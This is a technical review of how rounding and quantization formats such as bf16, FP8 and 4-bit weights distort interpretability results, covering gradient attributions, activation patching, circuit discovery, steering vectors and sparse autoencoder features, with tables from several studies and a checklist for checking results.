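With 4 bits, *q*_max is 7. The constant α, which is at most 1, controls clipping, and *s* is the width of a step. If α is 1 and the largest entry of *h* is 14, each step is 2 wide. Entries of 4.3 and 4.9 both become 4, so the slope between them is zero. The output changes only at the edges between steps, where it jumps.

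An exact backward pass is therefore useless. If it treats *s* as a constant, every entry gets a gradient of zero. If it differentiates *s* too, only the largest entry gets a gradient, because that entry alone sets the step width. With *g* for the gradient at the quantizer's output and *h*_k for the largest entry, the result is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_k} = \frac{g \cdot Q(h)}{h_k}$$

Gradient times input then gives this one entry a score of *g* · *Q*(*h*), which is the total that should be divided among all the vector's entries. Adding up the scores wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the total is right.

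Rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and software uses a substitute gradient instead. The most common one, the straight-through gradient, ignores the rounding and gives the quantizer a slope of 1, or 0 where it clips. PyTorch does the same when it rounds to bf16, treating the conversion as the identity in the backward pass.

The straight-through slope is the average slope of the quantizer's staircase, so it works for changes that cross many steps and fails for small ones. With steps of 2, an entry that moves from 0 to 12.9 changes the quantizer's output by 12, and integrated gradients with a straight-through slope would give 12.9. If the entry moves from 0 to 0.9, the output doesn't change, but the method still gives 0.9. Using more points on the integration path doesn't remove this error.

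Activation patching needs no derivative, so it can measure the effects of the quantized model's rounding steps directly. A small patch may still have no effect if it stays within one step, and a patch that changes the largest entry of a vector changes the step width for every other entry. The steps can be very wide. In the unrotated inputs that Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured, the largest entry was between 7 and 47 times the root mean square. At 4 bits, everything below a fourteenth of the largest entry rounds to zero, so at a ratio of 14, every entry smaller than the root mean square is lost. Many 4-bit methods rotate the vector first to spread out the large entries. After a full rotation, the ratio was 3.5 to 3.9, and for bell-shaped values only about a fifth of the entries would round to zero.

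This deletion does not behave like random noise. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu quantized the hidden states at a single block and then replaced the error with Gaussian noise of the same size, the noise impaired the model's ability to use context far less. Error bars computed by treating activation quantization as independent noise could therefore be much too small.

### Which model a finding is about

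A researcher who finds something in a quantized model can treat the quantization as measurement error or as part of the thing being measured.

One reason to treat the effects of rounding as error is that published findings are usually about a named model, such as Llama-3.1-70B, which has many quantized versions with different rounding. A head that matters in one 4-bit version but in no other version is weak evidence about what the model learned in training. Readers will also compare the result with work on the original weights.

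The quantized network may be the one that people use, so an explanation of its behaviour should cover the errors in its weights as well as what it learned. These errors can matter for safety, because a model may refuse a harmful request at one precision and comply at another. An auditor who studies only the higher-precision model could miss the reason. Some models also have no public higher-precision version. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-OSS-20B with most of its weights already in a 4-bit format.

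The right reference depends on which model the researcher wants to explain. Explaining the original model requires the unquantized weights in fp32. For a model with quantized weights, the reference expands those weights to fp32 without changing their values and does all the arithmetic in fp32. Any remaining disagreement with this reference is numerical error, while its difference from the original model is a real difference between two networks. If the model also quantizes activations, the reference has to keep those rounding steps, because removing them would change the function.

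The same reasoning applies to models released and served in bf16. The rounding of the weights is part of the released model, since nobody outside the developer can undo it and converting the weights to fp32 doesn't change their values. The rounding in the arithmetic varies with the GPU, the kernel and the batch size, so "the model in bf16" doesn't compute a single function. For most claims about mechanisms, it makes sense to study the released weights with accurate arithmetic and treat the bf16 arithmetic error as noise.

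Rounding errors belong in an explanation only if all bf16 runs share them or they decide the output being explained. Pythia-70M predicts text much worse in bf16 than in fp32, and an explanation of its bf16 output that left out rounding would miss the main cause. The same is true of an answer that depended on a near-tie between two tokens or two experts.

*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) shows why a study should state whether its claims are about the original model or only the quantized one. Dadfar asked Llama-3.1-70B to describe its own processing and found that runs with more words like "loop" had more repetitive activations. All the 70B runs used NF4 weights, and Dadfar acknowledges not having checked the result at full precision. The result needs that check before it can support a claim about Llama-3.1-70B in general, rather than only its 4-bit version.

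### Attributions before and after quantization

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, used integrated gradients to count the neurons that contribute most to a model's answers. They ran five models at fp16, 8-bit and NF4 precision on yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. They looked at feedforward neurons in the first, middle and last blocks and called a neuron salient if its score exceeded 80% of the highest score in its layer. They selected neurons in several ways, such as using only the most important token or the whole input, and pooled the results over the dataset.

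| Model | Salient neurons, 4-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1,104 | 1,154 | 966 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,942 | 5,100 | 4,693 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,393 | 1,279 | 1,280 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,765 | 3,878 | 4,111 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,113 | 1,479 | 1,487 |

Quantization raised the count in the two smallest models and lowered it in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Singh and Sajjad suggest that small models need more neurons to compensate for the rounding, while large ones lose some of their richer representations. Five models are too few to establish this, especially since Llama-2-7B has as many parameters as the other large models but doesn't follow the pattern.

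The counts in some individual blocks changed more than the totals. From 16 bits to 4 bits, the count in the first block of Mistral-7B fell from 513 to 142. In the first block of Qwen2.5-7B, it was 816 in 16 bits, 439 in 8 bits and 700 in 4 bits. This order is odd because a bigger rounding error should normally cause a bigger change. One possible reason is that the 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), also rounds most activations to 8 bits inside matrix products, so its gradients depend on a substitute for the derivative of rounding, whereas the 4-bit method, NF4, rounds only the weights.

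Singh and Sajjad report no drastic change that would discourage quantization. They also found almost the same number of dead neurons, which stay near zero on every input, at all three precisions. But two versions of a model could each have 1,280 salient neurons with none in common, so counts aren't enough to tell whether quantization preserved the attributions. The 80% rule also depends on the single highest score. If rounding raises that score by a quarter, a neuron that was just below the top will drop off the list even though its own score hasn't changed.

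Comparing attributions directly is less reassuring. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) compares explanations from five image classifiers with quantized weights to those from the fp32 versions. One dataset had test images of pizza and steak, and the other had two kinds of two-wheeled vehicle. The study used Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from gradients at the last convolutional layer, and LIME, which hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output. The table gives the average correlation with the fp32 explanation.

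| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

EfficientNet-B0 kept competitive accuracy at 8 bits, but its LIME explanations were almost unrelated to the original model's. Rabbi and colleagues compared the most important fifth of each image before and after quantization, and found that the two selections overlapped by 0.14 of their combined area. Two random selections of that size would overlap by 0.11.

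LIME uses no gradients, so a faulty backward pass can't explain the disagreement. LIME's random sampling might explain part of it. The near-perfect agreement for DenseNet161 shows that LIME can be stable, but sampling noise could be worse in a network whose output barely changes when parts of the image are removed. A second LIME run on the same fp32 network would show how much of the disagreement comes from quantization.

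Asking a language model which words mattered is a different kind of attribution, because it relies on the model's written answer. In a small test on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found that these answers were less faithful on average after quantization.

### Circuit discovery in 8 bits

Circuit discovery depends on thousands of small patching effects, so it is very sensitive to low precision. The standard algorithm, ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), starts with every connection between a model's components. It patches one connection at a time and deletes it if the output changes by less than a threshold. Each decision affects later ones because the algorithm continues with only the remaining connections.

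In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran ACDC with all weights and activations in 8 bits. They scored the results by AUC, which measures how well the method separates the connections in a known circuit from the rest over a range of thresholds (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). They then tried Per Attention Head Quantization (PAHQ), which computes the head under examination in fp32 and the other heads in 8 bits. The table gives the scores when ACDC measures changes in the whole output distribution.

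| Method | Indirect objects | Comparing numbers | Python documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC in fp32 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| ACDC with everything in 8 bits | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| PAHQ | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

With everything in 8 bits, the search did little better than guessing on indirect object identification, while PAHQ nearly matched fp32. On the same task, a separate measure of how faithfully the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour fell from 0.92 in fp32 to 0.27 in 8 bits, but only to 0.85 with PAHQ. PAHQ also cut the running time on GPT-2 from 99 minutes to 21 and the memory from 6.2 to 4.2 gigabytes.

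Wang and colleagues give two causes for the failure in 8 bits, underflow and the loss of fraction bits. They state that the smallest step in the E4M3 format is 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016, and that smaller differences underflow to zero. In fact, 2⁻⁶ is the smallest normal number. E4M3 also has subnormal numbers, which drop the leading 1 to represent values closer to zero and are spaced 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002, apart. Only values below about 0.001 round to zero. FP8 software also usually rescales values so that the largest is near the format's maximum of 448. If the largest value were 20, the smallest nonzero value would be about 0.00009. Underflow is therefore a weaker explanation than they suggest.

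The loss of fraction bits affects small contributions to large entries of the residual stream. Wang and colleagues state that the smaller number is lost completely when the exponents differ by more than 3. This limit is slightly too strict. E4M3 can represent 1 + 1/8 exactly, where the exponents differ by 3, but some numbers also survive at a difference of 4 because the sum rounds up. For example, 1 + 0.1 gives 1.125. With rounding to nearest, the smaller number always disappears when the difference is 5 or more.

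In E4M3, adding a contribution smaller than 1 to a residual stream entry of 20 leaves the entry unchanged, and rounding the output can remove any effect that remains. ACDC would then measure a change of zero and delete the connection, whether or not it mattered.

It is less clear that the gain comes from keeping the examined head in fp32. PAHQ also keeps everything outside attention in bf16, which would reduce the spacing between representable values near 20 from 2 to 0.125 if the residual stream is included. It loads the output weights of the examined head's whole layer in fp32 and converts the other heads' queries, keys and values to fp32 after computing them in 8 bits. A fair control would use the same mixture of formats but leave the examined head in 8 bits. If that control also scored near 0.96, most of the gain would come from the bf16 parts.

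The results at 4 bits support this doubt. When Wang and colleagues used 4 bits instead of 8 but kept the examined head in fp32, the AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.61 and the accuracy from 0.54 to 0.06. They suggest that the later layers had too few bits to pass on a small change from that head, which would limit the benefit of keeping it in fp32.

The evidence also comes from small models. The main tests used GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, a four-layer model and a two-layer model. Wang and colleagues also ran PAHQ on larger versions of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL, and found circuits that matched the full model about as closely as those found in GPT-2 small. But ACDC in fp32 was too slow at those sizes, so they had no unquantized result for comparison.

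### Causal patterns with 4-bit weights

Weight-only quantization does much less damage at the same number of bits. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) quantized the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to 4 and 2 bits and tested the model on short factual prompts. They focused on facts that the fp16 model got right and the 4-bit model got wrong.

In one experiment, hidden states from the fp16 model were patched into the quantized model at the same layer and token. In the 4-bit model, patching early layers at the last token of the subject's name restored much of the probability of the correct answer, so the later layers could still use the information. In the 2-bit model, the same patches did nothing. Setting hidden states to zero also showed that the 4-bit model depended on the same tokens and layers as the fp16 model, though less strongly, while the 2-bit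 model had no clear pattern.

The feedforward networks changed in a similar way. At 2 bits, over 30% of the gate inputs had the wrong sign, and the output was almost unrelated to the original. At 4 bits, the output's cosine similarity to the original was still about 0.8. That is enough to preserve a map of important layers and tokens averaged over many prompts. But two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 differ by 63% of that length, so a ranking of individual heads or neurons on one prompt could easily change.

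This kind of cross-model patching is also a practical way to address the question of target. A researcher with access to both versions can use it to find where they differ, and so whether a finding in one is likely to hold in the other.

A quantized model can produce similar outputs through different mechanisms. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) quantized only the heads that retrieve the correct name in indirect object identification and did all the arithmetic in fp32. They measured each component's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after quantization. In Pythia-410M, rounding the weights of ten heads to 4 bits removed 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54 because the rest of the network made up the other 1.16.

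Part of this repair comes from copy-suppression heads, which normally reduce the logit of the name the model is about to predict. When the retrieval heads send a weaker signal, the copy-suppression heads subtract less. Other heads and feedforward layers can contribute more, and the final normalization changes too. Comparing attributions between the two models would therefore show changes in components whose weights are identical.

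Gupta and colleagues chose a poor 4-bit grid for that test. With a better grid, 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in Pythia-410M and 91% in Pythia-12B, with some variation among the models between those sizes. The output is therefore a worse guide to how much the circuit has changed in the smaller model. Gupta and colleagues left the copy-suppression heads unquantized, and a fully quantized model might repair less because its repairing components would be damaged too.

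### Steering directions

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, usually the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) computed these vectors separately in fp16, 8-bit and NF4 versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cosine similarity with the fp16 vector was 0.989 to 0.998 in 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 in NF4. They describe both as weight-only quantization, but their 8-bit method appears to be LLM.int8(), which also rounds activations.

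Even the lowest of these values is high, but it still corresponds to a difference of a third of the vector's length. Steering can tolerate such a difference better than a ranking of components can, because many slightly different vectors push the model toward the same behaviour. Averaging over many prompts also removes much of the variation between individual activations, but a single-prompt attribution has neither this averaging nor steering's tolerance for such differences.

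When steering changed the text's sentiment by the same amount in 8 bits and fp16, it also reduced the models' accuracy on mathematics problems by about the same amount. The NF4 comparison was inconclusive. NF4 itself had a much larger effect on Mistral-7B, whose accuracy without steering fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. A researcher who compared a steered NF4 run with an unsteered fp16 run would wrongly attribute the loss from quantization to the steering vector.

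Bhandari and Wade always used a vector from the model they were steering. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, tested whether a direction found at full precision also reduces toxic text in the quantized model, using Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. The method groups activations into clusters and shifts each token's activation mainly according to the nearest clusters. Transferring the full-precision version to an NF4 model never left significantly more toxicity than refitting it there, though the confidence intervals don't rule out extra toxicity of up to 14% of what remains after steering with a single average vector. The full-precision direction was good enough for this purpose, even though NF4 had moved the average shift by 11 to 13% of its length at the method's standard settings.

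## Sparse autoencoder features under lower precision

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are more delicate than steering directions, because a small error in the hidden state can switch them on or off.

### How rounding switches features on and off

In the basic SAE, a feature is active whenever its pre-activation, $z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, is positive. Newer designs are stricter. A top-k SAE keeps only the *k* largest pre-activations. A JumpReLU SAE, the type that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained on Google's Gemma 3 models, has a learned threshold θ for each feature:

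$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If rounding adds an error *e* to the hidden state, each pre-activation moves by $w_i \cdot e$. Suppose a hidden state has length 100 and bf16 arithmetic moves it by 1%, which is within the range Lee measured for Gemma-4. The error then has length 1. Hidden states in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries, so an error in a random direction has a typical component of 1/√2304, or about 0.02, along an encoder direction of length 1. The table shows what this does to four features that all have a threshold of 2.00:

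| Feature | Exact pre-activation | With the error | Exact strength | Strength with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.00 | 30.02 | 30.00 | 30.02 |
| B | 12.00 | 11.98 | 12.00 | 11.98 |
| C | 2.01 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 0 |
| D | 1.99 | 2.01 | 0 | 2.01 |

The strong features change by less than 0.2%. C drops to zero and D gains as much strength as C loses, a change about a hundred times the error in their pre-activations. A top-k SAE with *k* = 3 would give the same result, because D would replace C as the third-strongest feature. In a basic SAE, features turn on when their pre-activations rise above zero, so a feature that wrongly turns on has a strength no larger than the error.

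The 0.02 figure holds only for errors in random directions. Khatri found that bf16 noise was largest in the directions where hidden states vary most, so the activations of features that point along those directions will change more.

### Survival as a correlation

One flip on one token says little about a feature as a whole, so researchers usually compare its strengths over hundreds of thousands of tokens, with and without rounding. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation *r*. If a feature's strength has standard deviation *S* and rounding adds independent noise with standard deviation *N*, then

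$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + N^2/S^2}}$$

A feature is commonly counted as surviving if *r* > 0.9. By this formula, a feature can pass with noise almost half as large as its variation (*N*/*S* = 0.48). At *r* = 0.5, the noise is 1.7 times as large as the variation. Correlation also ignores scale. If quantization halved a feature's strength on every token, *r* would still be 1, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would miss many cases.

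### A fixed SAE on a quantized model

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether features found in a full-precision model still work after quantization. Duan ran the fp16 and quantized versions of each model on the same Wikipedia text and encoded both sets of hidden states with the same public SAE. The tests used layer 4 of Pythia-70M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and counted only features that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens (5,688 in Pythia and 7,144 in Gemma). Duan classified a feature as surviving if the correlation between its activations in the two versions was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5.

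| Weights | Pythia-70M: survived | damaged | change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: survived | damaged | change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 98.3% | 0 | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0 | +2.6% |
| INT7 | 86.3% | 0 | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0 | −5.6% |
| INT6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0 | +4.0% |
| INT5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +18% |
| INT4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46% |

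On Gemma, INT7 improved perplexity by 5.6% while degrading 18.7% of the features, so someone choosing a format by perplexity would have preferred INT7 to the original. The improvement recurred in five separate samples of text. When Duan recomputed perplexity with longer contexts, INT6 also beat the original, by 3.5%, although only half the features had survived. Perplexity can also overstate the damage to features. Salishev and colleagues found a large loss of accuracy that came mostly from rounding the final logits, which are computed after every layer an SAE could read.

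The baseline Gemma perplexities seem too high, at 458 with short contexts and 46 with long ones. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page for an SAE of the same size at the same layer, lists a loss of 2.94 nats for the unmodified model, which is a perplexity of about 19. The difference in text probably doesn't explain a gap this large. A model that predicts badly may improve by accident when its weights change, so the INT7 gain might disappear in a better evaluation. The loss of features could remain, though Duan measured the features in the same short contexts.

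A feature's peak activation in the original model was the best single predictor of survival. At INT6, survival rose from 13% in the quarter of Pythia's features with the lowest peaks to 96% in the quarter with the highest, and from 5% to 92% on Gemma. The correlation formula would suggest this pattern, because quantization moves the pre-activations of weak and strong features by broadly similar amounts, which makes *N*/*S* larger for the weak ones. Features that fire rarely were no more fragile than common ones once Duan accounted for their strength.

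The survival rates depend on the cutoff and, even more, on the layer. Moving the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.8 raises survival on Pythia at INT6 from 62% to 80%, and moving it to 0.95 lowers it to 44%. When Duan repeated the Pythia sweep at layer 2, 99.95% of features survived INT6 and 94.7% survived INT5. Layer 4 inherits the errors of two more blocks, which may explain its lower survival, but its SAE may also have more weak features. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

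Duan also simulated the simplest kind of quantization, round-to-nearest with one scale per output channel of a weight matrix. Common formats such as NF4 have finer scales, and methods such as GPTQ and AWQ choose the rounded values more carefully, so a good 4-bit format probably does less damage than the INT4 row suggests. However, Duan did not quantize activations, and a format that also rounds them could do more damage than the table suggests.

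A feature that fails this test may still exist in the quantized model. The SAE learned its directions from the original hidden states, so if quantization slightly changes a feature's direction, the SAE's encoder will misread it. Studies of pruning, which sets some weights to zero, found different results for whole SAEs and for individual features. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights in the attention and feedforward layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*). By aggregate measures such as reconstruction error, the original SAEs described the pruned models almost as well as SAEs trained on them. Duan removed 16% of Gemma's weights by a cruder method, and 38.6% of individual features survived. An SAE trained on the original model can reconstruct the pruned model's hidden states well even when many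 of its features activate with different strengths.

INT8 weights look safe for published features at these two sites. At INT6 and below, a feature description written for the original model needs to be rechecked on the quantized model, especially if the feature is weak. Whether to study the quantized model at all is a separate decision.

### A fixed SAE on rounded activations

Rounding can also occur after the model has run, when a researcher saves its activations. Training SAEs uses so many activations that saving them requires a great deal of storage. For their SAEs on Gemma 2, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes (over 20 million gigabytes) of activations in 32-bit precision, as they report in *Gemma Scope*.

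Yeung (2026) measured how compressing a cache of activations affects SAE features in *How Small Can We Go?* The main tests used 20 million tokens of activations from layer 6 of GPT-2 small and a top-k SAE with 12,288 features, 32 of them active per token. Yeung made every compressed version from the same fp32 cache. In the fixed-SAE test, Yeung ran the compressed activations through an SAE trained on the fp32 cache. In the retraining test, Yeung trained a new SAE on the compressed activations and counted an original feature as recovered if its correlation with some feature of the new SAE was above 0.9.

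| Change | Fixed SAE, mean correlation | Features recovered by retraining | Seed-stable features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Smallest fp32 step on one value in a million | 1.00000 | 70.5% | – |
| fp16 storage | 0.99997 | 60.6% | 95.7% |
| bf16 storage | 0.9998 | 55.6% | 93.3% |
| bf16 forward pass, fp32 storage | 0.998 | 51.2% | 94.2% |
| 8-bit storage, one scale per token | 0.996 | 46.6% | 91.5% |
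| 4-bit storage, standardized and rotated | 0.985 | 37.7% | 88.8% |
| 4-bit storage, one scale per token | 0.840 | 15.6% | 58.9% |
| New random seed, same activations | – | 23.0% | – |

With a fixed SAE, 16-bit storage has little effect, and every feature stayed above the 0.9 cutoff in both fp16 and bf16. Carefully compressed 4-bit activations also passed, but the crude 4-bit format left only 36.7% of features above the cutoff. The crude format is less accurate because each hidden state has a few very large entries. Subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before quantizing fixes this without making the file noticeably larger. Yeung also tried a rotation, which gave no detectable further improvement.

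Yeung then tested the explanation behind the worked example above. A feature's margin on a token is the gap between its pre-activation and the largest pre-activation that the top-k rule leaves out. For eleven formats whose error resembles random noise, Yeung used only each feature's margins and the typical size of the error to predict how much the feature would degrade. The predicted and measured rankings had a median correlation of 0.98. The correlation was lowest, at 0.74, for fp16, where there was very little damage to rank. In the crude 4-bit format, 84% of a typical degraded feature's squared error came from tokens where the feature had switched on or off.

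Lieberum and colleagues had found something similar for Gemma 2, where running both the model and the SAE in bf16 instead of fp32 had a negligible effect on how well the SAE preserved the model's predictions at a given number of active features. Both this result and Yeung's correlations are averages over many features and tokens. A published feature can therefore keep its description, firing rate and strongest examples when someone reads it from a 16-bit cache. But these averages don't guarantee that a weak feature will stay active on a particular token, because it can switch off there and still have a correlation of 0.999.

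### Retraining on slightly different activations

Rounding activations to fp16 barely affected a fixed SAE, but when Yeung trained a new SAE on the rounded activations, it learned a very different dictionary. Only 60.6% of the original features reappeared, even though the starting weights and token order were the same. Retraining on byte-identical copies of the original activations reproduced every feature exactly, so the rounding caused the whole difference.

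The size of the rounding error had surprisingly little effect on how many features the new SAE recovered. Yeung changed 15,335 of the cache's 15 billion values, each by the smallest step that fp32 allows, and the new SAE recovered 70.5% of the features. The fp16 error is about a hundred million times larger but lowered recovery by only ten more percentage points. Most of the features lost after the tiny change had shifted rather than vanished, since 89.8% had a match at a looser cutoff of 0.7.

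A likely reason is that training amplifies small differences, much as text generation does after one token changes. SAE training can end at many different solutions, and a small early change can lead it to a different one. Yeung repeated one training run but altered a single batch of activations by one part in ten million. When the altered batch came at the first of 8,000 steps, the final SAE recovered 64.7% of the features, about as few as when every batch was altered. When it came at step 4,000, the SAE recovered 99.9%. This test used a single seed, and the first batch also sets one of the SAE's starting values, which may explain some of the loss from the early change.

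### Why a new seed is the yardstick

With fp16 storage, the method recovers 60.6% of the features, compared with only 23.0% when the random seed changes and every activation stays the same. The 60.6% figure therefore doesn't show that fp16 storage destroys two fifths of a model's features. Nobody regards one seed as more correct than another, so the method's results already vary this much on perfect data. If rounding changes fewer features than a new seed does, it adds less uncertainty than a choice researchers make arbitrarily.

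Others had found this instability earlier. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features by the directions of their weights and found that SAEs trained from two different seeds shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B. Top-k SAEs were less stable than basic ones trained with a penalty on total activity. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. They used a looser matching criterion, and Yeung's figure for features shared across seeds rises from 23% to 59% when the cutoff falls from 0.9 to 0.7. These percentages are comparable only between studies that use the same criterion and training set-up.

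The tiny fp32 change serves as a second control, showing that about three quarters of the apparent degradation from fp16 could arise from almost any disturbance. But Yeung warns against subtracting one figure from the other, because the two effects may not be additive.

Comparing rounding with a change of seed could still mislead if rounding damages the same features every time, because averaging over repeated runs wouldn't remove that bias. Yeung checked for this using 774 seed-stable features, which had all reappeared in two other fp32 runs. With the rotated 8-bit format, only 0.13% of them were missing from all three retrained SAEs, compared with 24% for the crude 4-bit format. The 4-bit format also recovered fewer features than a new seed did at every site tested, so both comparisons indicate real damage.

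The comparison also depends on training length. With ten times as much training, agreement between seeds rose to 42.3% and the fp16 figure fell to 50.6%, leaving a much smaller gap. Even the longest run covered only 328 million tokens, counting repeats, while Lieberum and colleagues used at least 4 billion. For JumpReLU SAEs, the fp16 figure was 26.4% and the figure for a new seed was about 24%, which is too close to rank the storage formats.

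Whether a published feature reappears under other seeds matters more than the precision of the cache. In Yeung's short runs, three quarters of the features did not reappear when the seed changed, but those that did nearly always survived 16-bit storage. A convincing description does not show that a feature will reappear, because Paulo and Belrose found that many features unique to one seed were quite easy to interpret.

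It is less clear how much a lost feature matters. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, and that as a group they covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run. On this view, each SAE divides up the same information differently. Yeung's results support this for whole sets of features but much less for single ones. Combining four features of a retrained SAE could rebuild only 12 to 15% of the lost features, whether the loss came from a tiny fp32 change, fp16, 4-bit storage or a new seed.

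### Activations from a bf16 forward pass

Many caches contain rounding errors before compression because the model ran in bf16. Yeung computed the GPT-2 cache this way and stored the results in fp32. The activations changed by 0.98%, close to what Khatri measured in larger models. Across three seeds, retraining recovered between 49.7% and 51.2% of the features. This was 1.8 to 3.0 points worse than an fp32 forward pass followed by rotated 8-bit storage, which takes a quarter of the space. With three times as much training, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

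Retraining on fp32 activations with 1% random noise also recovered 51.2% of the features, so the bf16 errors affected retraining much like random noise of the same size. Retraining on accurate activations stored in bf16 recovered more (55.6%), as expected when rounding happens once instead of many times. Still, retraining on activations from the bf16 forward pass recovered more than twice as many features as retraining with a new seed, and the forward pass ran 2.2 times as fast.

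Training an SAE on bf16 activations is not by itself a reason to doubt its published features. However, retraining it on activations from an fp32 forward pass will probably produce a somewhat different dictionary, even with the same seed.

### Training the autoencoder itself in low precision

SAE training can also use low-precision arithmetic. A researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, posting as chanind-goodfire, tested eleven training recipes in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (2026). The SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained on 500 million tokens of activations from one layer of Gemma-2-2B or Qwen2.5-3B. Both models ran in bf16 throughout, so even the "full-precision" SAEs learned from bf16 activations.

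Storing the SAE's weights in bf16 or multiplying in FP8 did almost no harm. Reducing the precision of the optimizer state did more. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. Together they take twice as much memory as the weights, which is a strong reason to compress them. The table gives the reconstruction error, relative to full precision, on Gemma's sequence-start tokens, which were excluded from training and whose activation norms are about 14 times as large as usual.

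| Weights and arithmetic | Optimizer state | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | fp32 | 1.00 |
| bf16 weights | fp32 | 0.99 |
| FP8 matrix products | fp32 | 0.98–1.05 |
| bf16 weights | bf16 | 1.22 |
| bf16 weights | 8-bit integers, stochastic rounding | 2.1 |
| bf16 weights | 8-bit integers | 23 |
| bf16 weights | 4-bit integers | 24 |
| bf16 weights | FP8 | 66 |

Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so small updates are preserved on average instead of always being rounded away. It removed most of the damage and made each step take about 1.6% longer. The failures appeared only on unusually large activations. On another group of excluded tokens, whose activations were smaller than average, every recipe stayed within 24% of full precision.

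A standard benchmark did not detect the problem. On Gemma, SAEs trained with 8-bit optimizer state scored an average of 0.0027 lower than full-precision SAEs across 113 classification tasks (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). That gap is smaller than the difference of up to 0.0056 between full-precision SAEs trained with different seeds. The benchmark averages over ordinary tokens, so it hides a failure that affects only a fraction of a percent of them.

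JumpReLU training failed in another way. With the same settings and a target of 100 active features per token, the full-precision run ended with 17, the run with 8-bit optimizer state ended with 70, and the run that added stochastic rounding ended with 86. The full-precision run missed the target by the most, so lower precision didn't simply reduce quality. But the three runs were supposed to produce comparable SAEs, and the difference wasn't visible in the training loss. Threshold updates were about 13 times too small with 8-bit state, because rounding erased much of each change before it could accumulate. Keeping the thresholds' optimizer state in fp32 restored nearly normal behaviour in a shorter test with one seed.

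A published feature from an SAE trained with 8-bit optimizer state can be as useful as any other on ordinary text, but its activity at the start of a sequence deserves little trust unless training used stochastic rounding. The description of a JumpReLU SAE's training should include the precision of the thresholds' optimizer state, because it can change how many features are active on each token. These tests compared the quality of whole SAEs. Yeung easily changed a dictionary by altering a few values, so two training recipes with equal scores will probably still produce many different features.

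## Choosing a precision and checking a result

Running a whole study in fp32 would avoid most rounding problems, but it doubles the memory for a bf16 model's weights and can nearly triple the running time. Most claims don't require this. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, and researchers can stop once the effects they measure are clearly larger than the errors they have found.

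| Step | Added cost | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Name the model, its weight format and the compute format | None | Effects of quantization that pass for properties of the original model |
| Compute logits, metric and sums in fp32 | About 2 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model, almost nothing for a two-token metric | Tied scores, jumps of 0.125, totals that stop growing |
| Use the same batch shape on both sides of a comparison | Some wasted computation on padding | Changes in the order of addition that look like effects |
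| Run a familiar prompt on a second device | Seconds for a small model | A broken backend |
| Compare unpatched runs at two batch sizes | Two forward passes per prompt | Noise from the order of addition |
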